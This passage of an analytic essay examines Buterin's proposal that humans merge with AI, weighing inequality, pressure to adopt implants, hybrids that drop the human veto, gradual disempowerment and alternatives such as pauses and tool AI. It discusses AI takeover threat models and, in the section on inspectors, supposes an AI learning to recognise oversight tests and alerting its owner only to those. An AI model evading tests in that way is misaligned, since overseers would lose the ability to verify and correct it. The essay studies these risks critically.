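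Wexler's argument is stronger for today's headsets. Implants that write to the brain are different because privacy law barely covers them. A company could leave every recording untouched and still change a decoder, alter the stimulation or stop making batteries. A 2025 review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, found no studies of the legal questions that removing an implant raises about its data. A merged person would need rules on updates and long-term support at least as much as rules on data.

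### Gains that spread and gains that shut others out

Even if every owner had perfect control, merging could still concentrate power by giving some people abilities that others lack. That risk depends on how the abilities are used. If an implant helps the water manager find leaks, everyone in the region gets more water, including people who never get an implant. But if she uses it to out-argue the manager of the next region over a shared river, her people gain exactly what the others lose. Economists call this second kind of advantage positional, because it exists only while others lack it. If both managers get implants, they both undergo brain surgery without increasing the amount of water to share.

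Many abilities both benefit everyone and give the people who have them an advantage over others. A brilliant lawyer may improve the law for everyone and also beat less brilliant lawyers in court.

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan treats literacy, science and computers as earlier enhancements of the human mind. They began with a few people and became more valuable as more people had them. Literacy, for example, is of little use to someone who is the only person who can read. Buchanan expects some biomedical enhancements to spread in the same way, and thinks critics are too quick to imagine them as luxuries for the rich. But he doesn't trust markets to spread them unaided. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he has proposed an international institute that would reward inventors for making valuable technologies widely available and, as a last resort, allow others to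 produce them without the owner's permission.

Literacy is an encouraging example, but it took centuries to reach most people, and those who could read ran churches and governments in the meantime.

### When a head start lasts

An early advantage grows if its owner can use it to gain more. Suppose two investors each have $100,000. One gets an implant and earns 10% a year, while the other earns 5%. After ten years they have about $259,000 and $163,000. Then the second investor gets the same implant, and both earn 10% from then on. Ten years later they have about $673,000 and $422,000. The first investor is still 59% richer, and the gap in dollars has grown from $96,000 to $250,000, even though their abilities were equal for the last ten years. Political influence can work the same way if those who have it write the rules for getting more.

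Falling prices help most when early buyers can't use their advantage to gain further advantages. Suppose an implant saves its owner an hour of typing a day. It costs $100,000 at first, its price falls 30% a year, and an ordinary family can afford $3,000. The price reaches that level in about ten years, since 100,000 × 0.7¹⁰ is roughly 2,800. Early buyers will have had ten years of shorter working days, but from then on everybody saves the same hour. Mobile phones followed roughly this course.

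The price of surgery doesn't usually fall like the price of electronics. Powell and Zhou report that the US government's health insurance agency agreed to pay $150,000 for an Argus II, and that the operation and rehabilitation added $350,000. If the device's price had fallen by 30% a year for a decade while the other costs stayed the same, the total would have dropped from $500,000 to about $354,000. Surgical robots might lower the cost of the operation, and healthy people may need less rehabilitation than someone learning to see again. Wearables don't require surgery, which is a reason to hope that milder forms of merging will spread widely.

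The size of the advantage matters more than the price. In the investors' case, a ten-year lead left a gap of 59%. If merged people doubled their abilities every year and others stayed as they were, a ten-year lead would make them about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as capable, and they could then decide whether anyone else was allowed to catch up.

### Buterin's two replies

Buterin points out that ChatGPT already divides people into enhanced and unenhanced. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks society is equal now and implants would end that, but it doesn't settle how large a divide people should accept. A person without ChatGPT can borrow a friend's phone and try the free version in five minutes, and the chatbot doesn't make its users a thousand times faster than their neighbours. Because that gap is small and shrinking, it gives no reassurance about implants, which could create a large gap that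 may grow.

His other reply is that independent superintelligent AI would make all these problems worse. He is right if that AI takes control from everyone, since power is less concentrated when a few people hold it than when no human does. This also gives him a reason to accept some inequality in order to keep humans in charge. But merging has less of an advantage when the AI obeys someone. The political elite of 500 that Buterin fears could rule a country as firmly by merging with superintelligent AI as by commanding it.

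Buterin's own argument against "polytheistic" AI undermines this reply. He argues that the strongest self-improving AI would pull ahead of the rest. Merged humans would have to improve themselves at close to that speed to keep up with the AIs, and if they did, the strongest of them would pull ahead for the same reason. Merging could avoid this only if something else, such as a law or a shared open design, kept merged humans roughly level with one another while they still improved fast enough to compete. The open-source approach Buterin prefers would help, but open designs don't give everyone equal amounts of hardware, electricity or surgery.

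### Whether the enhanced would exclude everyone else

Émile Torres, whose objection to a new species of uploads appeared in The Nation, also argues that the digital afterlife "is not for the 99.9 percent". Torres predicts that the technology industry's richest men, who already live in gated communities and own apocalypse bunkers, would never let the masses join them in the cloud.

Bunkers are weak evidence about who would get implants. Rich people have also made fortunes by selling computers and phones to nearly everyone, and a company with a working memory implant would make far more money by selling it widely than by selling it only to a few hundred friends. Torres's prediction is more plausible for implants whose advantage depends on other people not having them. An investor with a method for beating the market doesn't sell it at a price the public could pay, because it would stop working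 once everybody had it. People whose implants gave them a decisive lead in politics or war would have the same reason to keep the technology to themselves. The public would therefore be most likely to be denied the abilities that give the most power over others.

Buchanan partly answers the fear that enhanced people would count for more morally. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), he argues that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons and answer for their conduct has full moral status, and having more of that ability doesn't increase it. People already apply this principle when they give a Nobel laureate and a bus driver one vote each. On this view, enhanced people would have no good argument for treating unenhanced people as lesser beings.

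Buchanan recognizes that equal status doesn't guarantee equal rights. Societies set standards of competence for making contracts or refusing treatment, and children don't meet them. If enhanced people became the majority, they could raise those standards. In a town where merged residents negotiated a 300-page lease in four seconds and courts assumed that every adult could follow it, an unmerged tenant would need a guardian to rent a flat, even though she may be as much a person as her landlord. In earlier work with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, Buchanan pointed out that how a society organizes its work determines who can take part in it. On that view, the town could respect her without enhancing her, by keeping leases short enough for her to read.

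### Pressure on people who would rather refuse

Competition can leave people with little choice about merging, even if nobody forces them. Suppose two equally talented architects each win half the contracts in a city. If only one gets an implant, she wins 80%. The other can accept the remaining 20%, or get an implant too and return to half. If he gets one, both have made a reasonable decision, but they have had surgery and win no more contracts than before.

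Explicit orders to use implants are most likely in the armed forces. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering BCIs for silent communication and faster decisions, and that researchers have discussed devices to control fear. Soldiers have to obey their superiors, so their consent would mean less than a civilian's. Erler and Müller expect civilians to face pressure to use headsets, as some already have in Chinese schools and companies, but think that coercion to accept implants is less relevant for the foreseeable future. They are probably right about devices that only move a cursor, but the architects' problem begins when an implant makes healthy people better at their jobs.

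Laws can remove some of the pressure. Several US states, starting with Wisconsin in 2006, have forbidden employers to require workers to have a microchip implanted. The lawmakers had identification tags in mind, but they could extend the principle to BCIs. Employers could still favor applicants whose implants make them faster, though, and a ban on that would be very hard to enforce. When an implant's benefit is an advantage over other people, an agreement that nobody gets it may serve everyone better than a right to refuse it, much as athletes who would rather not take drugs benefit from a ban on them.

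Many people would want such protection. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Its widespread use would be good for society according to 13% and bad according to 56%, and 78% would not want the chip themselves. Around six in ten expected people to feel pressure to get one, and more than half expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. By contrast, about three quarters favoured medical implants that help paralysed people move.

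The survey was done a year before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have shifted. What people say about an imaginary chip is also a poor guide to what they will do when their colleagues have one. Many who once saw no need for a mobile phone now carry one everywhere. But if four in five people really would rather not have an implant, a programme that relies on implants alone to keep power in human hands would make most people choose between an operation they don't want and dependence on the minority who had it.

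## Whether competition would replace merged humans in turn

Buterin wants people to merge with AI so that they don't end up as its pets. But people who refuse an implant, or can't get one, could still become the pets of superintelligent humans. The merged humans might not be safe either, because those who leave more decisions to their AI could outcompete those who leave fewer. Critics of merging therefore argue that it only moves the successor problem, the risk that a more capable kind of mind takes over the future and does not carry on what humans care about.

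### People who stay as they are

Suppose a tenth of the people in the water manager's region have merged, she among them, and the rest elect a council to supervise her. Buterin's reasons for thinking that humans can't command a superintelligent AI then apply to the council's supervision of her. She thinks far faster than its members and knows more, and she could probably talk them into almost anything. If they insist on checking her work while a neighboring council leaves its own manager alone, the neighboring region will be better run. After a few dry summers, voters will ask why their council interferes.

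Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) described the likely position of such people long before Buterin's essay. Hanson imagined that uploading arrives before any AI as capable as a person. The uploads work for less than other people do, so wages fall, but total wealth rises. Anyone who owns a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. But Hanson told readers who didn't want to become one of the much-copied uploads to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

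A summary of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* also has humans living comfortably on the margins. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed humans could go on living well above subsistence while far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to keep going. These humans would be pets in Buterin's sense, because they would be well off but wouldn't decide where society was heading.

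Unmerged people might not stay comfortable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without them. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Their argument is about AI, but unmerged people would lose the same leverage if merged humans took over their work. An unmerged pensioner's shares would be worth something only as long as merged judges and police officers chose to protect them.

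Hanson is more hopeful. Like Bostrom, he observes that groups strong enough to seize everything rarely do, partly, he says, because their members have friends outside the group. Violence is more common between peoples who live apart, so he advises against banishing uploads to space or the sea. If he is right, merged humans would make safer neighbours than independent AIs, since they would start with unmerged parents, spouses and friends. That protection would weaken over generations if the two groups stopped mixing.

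### Hybrids that leave the human out

Even if everybody merged, hybrids would still compete. At first, the water manager approves every plan. Later she checks only the kinds of plan that have gone wrong before. To save more time, her AI treats a minute's silence as consent, and then a second's. Eventually it predicts her answer and doesn't ask. Each change speeds up the work, and each may be sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. If she expects the AI to do all the forecasting next year, she won't practise it this year, which will give her a better reason to hand it over.

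Buterin relies on the same pressure when he argues that unenhanced humans can't stay in command. A human veto inside a hybrid is also a form of human control, and it slows the hybrid down because the AI has to wait for a slower brain. If competition puts human control at a disadvantage, as Buterin believes, hybrids that drop the veto should outperform those that keep it. If it doesn't, he loses one of his two reasons for thinking that humans with ordinary tools can't stay in charge.

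He could answer that the premise holds for a person at a keyboard, but that a person with an implant contributes more than enough to make up for the delay they cause. That may be true for a while, but his answer requires it to stay true as AI improves, and he has conceded to Wiblin that it might not.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined such competition among uploads that can hire specialized modules for particular mental tasks. Instead of learning arithmetic, an upload could rent a module whenever it did its accounts, and it could rent others to put its thoughts into words or run its affairs. The modules would do each job better than the upload's own faculties, so uploads that still thought for themselves would fall behind. Bostrom feared that once uploads had outsourced everything, nothing conscious might be left, and the world could be full of intricate and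 highly intelligent activity but contain no one whose welfare mattered.

In another of his scenarios, minds stay conscious but give up humour, art, play and love. People may have evolved some of these partly to display their qualities to one another, and a society that could inspect minds directly would have less need for such displays.

Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities, without claiming they were likely. The loss of consciousness is the most speculative part. The loss of agency is easier to believe, because it requires only that the water manager rent one module to rank her options and another to decide which of her goals matters most this summer.

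If people could copy themselves, competition would change values faster, because the values of those who made the most copies would spread. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who will agree to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to find life worth living. She keeps making copies until pay in her trade falls to that level. Lawyers who want more from life lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her. Hanson expects that over many rounds of copying, uploads would give up "frills" that don't make them more productive and would come to see the deletion of a recent copy as not much worse than forgetting what happened at a party. He thinks the desire for children might be the hardest to change, although children would be a poor investment. Lenders could speed up the process by seeking out capable people with extreme values.

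Caplan thought even this picture was too human. In a 2016 list of objections to *The Age of Em*, published on Econlib, he asked why employers who copied only a tiny sample of humanity wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, the choice of whom to copy could remove much of what people value before anyone altered a mind.

Hanson's 1994 scenario depends on uploading arriving before human-level AI, which now seems unlikely. If AI comes first, uploads will have to compete with AIs as well as with each other, which makes their position worse.

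### How quickly a small advantage adds up

How long people would have to respond depends on how much hybrids gain by dropping the human veto. Suppose the hybrids without a veto start with 1% of all hybrids' wealth and grow faster than the others by g a year. Let R be their wealth divided by the wealth of the hybrids that keep the veto. With continuous growth,

R(t) = (1/99) × e^(gt).

The two groups hold equal shares when R is 1, which happens after ln 99 ÷ g years, or about 4.6 ÷ g. With an advantage of 5 percentage points a year, hybrids without a veto hold half the total after about 92 years. With an advantage of 50 points, they reach half after about nine years.

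| Growth advantage of hybrids without a veto | Years to half the total, starting from 1% | Years to half the total, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 919 | 1,842 |
| 5 points a year | 92 | 184 |
| 50 points a year | 9 | 18 |

If hybrids with 99.99% of the wealth, rather than 99%, obeyed a rule to keep the veto, the rest would start with one-hundredth as much wealth but would need only about twice as long to catch up.

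Nobody knows what the real advantage would be. A trading firm might gain a great deal from faster thinking, but a water board might gain little, because its concrete would set no faster. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes sides. If managers saw rivals doing better without a veto, many would probably drop theirs, and the change would come sooner. Hanson's forecasts for uploads are more dramatic. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he expects their economy to double at least every month, while today's world economy doubles about every 15 years. At that rate, uploads who began with a millionth of the world's wealth would own half of it in about 20 months.

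A falling share doesn't have to mean poverty. If hybrids with a veto grew at 3% a year, they would be about 16 times as rich after 92 years, even though their share had dropped to half. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the human version of this, in which people stay prosperous but direct less and less of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", by contrast, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs have outbid them for land and energy. A shrinking share is most dangerous when both groups want something in fixed supply, such as a river, or when the richer group can use force.

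### What could stop it

The process would stall if dropping the veto brought no real advantage. Customers might insist on a person who can answer for a decision, or the human part might catch enough serious mistakes to justify the delay. This could easily be true of family courts and hospitals. It is less likely in finance or war, where a few seconds can decide who wins. Winners in those fields also gain money and power that they can use elsewhere.

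Governments could also cancel the advantage. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax minds that had discarded everything but efficiency to support the others. Hanson prefers taxing uploads and their copies to forbidding them. He argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it. Computers would improve in the meantime, making the change more sudden and more unequal.

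In the growth example, a yearly tax of about 5% on the wealth of hybrids without a veto would keep the shares steady. If their advantage were 50 percentage points, the tax would have to be about 39%, and they would have a strong incentive to hide their wealth, move it or fight. Hanson warns against especially heavy taxes on uploads.

Inspectors would also need to distinguish a real veto from a formality. Someone who approves every plan may agree with all of them, or may have stopped reading. Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and inspectors could test a hybrid by sending it plans that its owner ought to refuse. But a clever AI might learn to recognize the tests and alert its owner only to those.

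Buterin's wider programme suggests another protection, making defence so much easier than attack that slower groups can survive beside faster ones. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and an attacker needs ten times as much as the defender to win. If one group's resources grow 5 percentage points a year faster, it reaches that ratio after about 46 years (ln 10 ÷ 0.05). With a 50-point advantage, it takes less than five. If the attacker needs a thousand times as much, it takes about 138 years and 14 years respectively. So a fixed defensive advantage only delays defeat, and the advantage must keep growing to protect a slower group permanently. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, since attackers have other uses for their resources and other rivals to worry about, and small countries often survive next to large ones.

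Good defences could preserve the lives, values and local freedom of people who had fallen behind. But they wouldn't give those people a deciding influence over the world, so human primacy would be lost outside their borders. Buterin can't easily rely on defence here, either, since he turned to merging partly because he doubted that ordinary defences could protect people from superintelligence. If such defences could hold off a superintelligent hybrid, they might also hold off an independent AI.

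### What a human starting point is worth

Defenders of merging can accept that successors will change but reply that merged ones would begin as human beings who had consented. This is a real advantage, since human biology makes some concerns, such as love for one's children, very common, and engineers don't yet know how to give an AI concerns that are as dependable.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be humanity's descendants too, and that people exaggerate the difference between them and human descendants. He says people now pass on most of what shapes behaviour through culture, and developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a respect for liberty. He expects that AIs will tend to pass these on when they build better AIs.

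In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replies to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. He objects that their argument applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, so it would count against future humans as well as future AIs. To those who say AIs will change faster, he answers that human culture also changes fairly quickly, and that he sees no reason to measure change by clock time rather than by how much the creatures experience. He also doubts that people will lose all influence early on, because they may have a long time to reward good behaviour and respond to bad.

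Hanson's argument is awkward for Buterin, because if AIs are just another kind of descendant, a future run by hybrids has no special claim to be the human one. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* accuses Hanson of all-or-nothing thinking, since people can welcome some changes in their descendants' values and still be appalled if those descendants came to approve of murder and torture. Earlier generations also didn't endorse the changes in human values that followed them, as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, so past drift is no reason to be relaxed about more of it. These are good replies, but Hanson is right that descent from humans doesn't guarantee that human values will survive. If competition changed hybrids as much as it would change AIs, their human origins would only delay the loss of those values.

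The outcome may depend on who decides which hybrids spread. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted by a reader of Hanson's essay, compares AIs with dogs. Most breeds are friendly because humans decide which dogs have puppies, and animals that escape such control go feral. Boudry considers present AI domesticated, since people choose which systems to develop and release. Hybrids might similarly stay humane if people who cared about that decided which software they could install and whether they could copy themselves. In Hanson's upload economy, lenders seeking a good return make those choices.

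The defence from consent does not cover every hybrid. The first people to merge agreed to merge, and each hybrid that dropped its veto may have agreed to that, but the hybrids that kept their vetoes never agreed to lose their influence to the others.

### Whether people would have time to correct it

A society that noticed what was happening might change course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often organized against technologies they disliked and changed how others used them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects that the mere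 prospect of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

This objection is persuasive if the change takes 92 years. Hybrids without a veto would still hold less than a tenth of the total after 45 years, so opponents would have decades to act while they were still the stronger side, if they noticed such a small shift. With a 50-point advantage, the same group would go from a tenth of the total to nine tenths in about nine years, less time than Neuralink took from its founding to reach its first few dozen patients.

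Kulveit and colleagues also argue that opposition might fail even when it has time, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Jedlička argues that conflict makes more futures possible, including some that could be worse than a slow decline.

Merging might only need to be temporary. A small group of enhanced researchers could work out how to make AI safe and then go back to ordinary life. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests that a digital human might help a great deal with alignment. Competition would have little time to do damage, since a 5-point advantage would raise the share of hybrids without a veto from 1% to only about 1.6% in ten years.

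This reply depends the least on hybrids being stable, and it doesn't need millions of people to have surgery. But the researchers would have to finish before anyone built a dangerous AI with no human in it, and then give up their abilities when they might be the most powerful people alive. Buterin's own polls suggest that people wouldn't want to trust any small group that much.

### Alternatives to merging

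Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, founded his research institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence but soon became more worried about the dangers, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. He now calls for a complete and indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. While a shutdown lasted, neither hybrids nor AIs could pull ahead, and differences between people would stay within the ordinary human range. The four goods would be about as safe as they are today, though in many countries they aren't very safe now. The world would also have to enforce the ban and go years without whatever advanced AI might have cured or invented.

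A less drastic proposal is to keep AI as a tool. In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should not combine high intelligence, broad abilities and autonomy in one system, and that governments should cap the computing power used to train and run AI. But tools face much the same pressure as hybrids. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a program that acts on its own will usually be more useful than one that only advises a person. Developers therefore have a reason to remove the person, just as the water manager has a reason to stop checking plans. Without rules, tools are no more stable than implants, but they are easier to give up because nobody needs an operation, and a government can withdraw a product from sale more easily than it can regulate what happens inside citizens' heads.

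Yudkowsky has also urged people to use a shutdown to make some humans more intelligent by biological means, in the hope that they could solve alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveyed the possible methods in 2024 and thought genetic ones more promising than brain-computer interfaces. Biological enhancement adds no AI to the mind, so competition can't remove the human part and leave only the AI. Enhanced people would still have an advantage over everyone else, but probably a much smaller one than hybrids would.

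In 2014, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by 11 or 12 points if geneticists could predict intelligence well. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the predictors then available would add only about 2.5 points. Editing many genes at once might eventually do more, but with greater risks. None of these methods would let anyone keep pace with a mind a thousand times faster, so biological enhancement is meant to help people build AI more wisely later and can't replace restraint now. It would also be slow, because a child born in 2030 would be unlikely to do much research before the early 2050s, and nobody has demonstrated a treatment that greatly raises the intelligence of healthy adults.

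### The coordination dilemma

A pause, a rule that AI must remain a tool and a plan to enhance people first all depend on governments restraining independent AI. Merging appealed to Buterin because it did not seem to require this. But if hybrids gain an advantage by dropping the human veto, someone has to stop them, in every country and for as long as the technology exists. A hybrid whose human part no longer does anything is in effect an independent AI, so an authority able to find and stop such hybrids could presumably also stop a company from building an independent AI. If Buterin is right that no acceptable authority could do this, nobody can keep hybrids human. Otherwise, people can restrain independent AI and have no urgent reason to merge.

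A defender of merging might say that it makes the rule easier to keep. A country that had given up advanced AI altogether could gain a great deal by cheating, whereas a country of capable hybrids would gain only whatever advantage an AI alone has over a hybrid. Merged inspectors might also be better at catching cheats. So enforcement too weak to uphold a total ban could still be strong enough to keep humans in hybrids.

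That middle ground probably exists while AIs are only somewhat better than hybrids, but it shrinks as AIs improve, because the gain from cheating grows. A rule about hybrids is also harder to check than Aguirre's proposed caps, because nobody can measure how much of a decision took place in someone's brain. The caps rely on the fact that training a very advanced AI currently takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can count. If everyone had a powerful AI of their own, inspectors could also no longer treat a large computer as a warning sign.

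Advanced AI might make lasting enforcement possible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how AI systems could preserve a rule, such as a ban on certain weapons or a requirement that decisions be democratic, with almost no risk of introducing errors. Emulated human minds could judge cases that nobody had foreseen. A requirement that every hybrid keep a working veto could presumably last in the same way. But people would first need AIs they could trust with permanent power over everyone, and anyone who had such AIs would already have solved most of the problem that merging was supposed to get around. A power that could hold every mind to its rules forever would also be very close to the unending regime Buterin fears.

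Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible. He thinks the problem is especially bad for anyone who rejects on principle every collective way of steering the future. Buterin doesn't go that far, since he accepts liability laws and has wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be popular. The restraint needed at first might also require much less than a world government. If the few countries that can make or buy the most advanced chips in bulk agreed to hold back independent AI for thirty years, researchers could use that time to test implants on volunteers, and nobody would have to accept one just to keep up with a machine.
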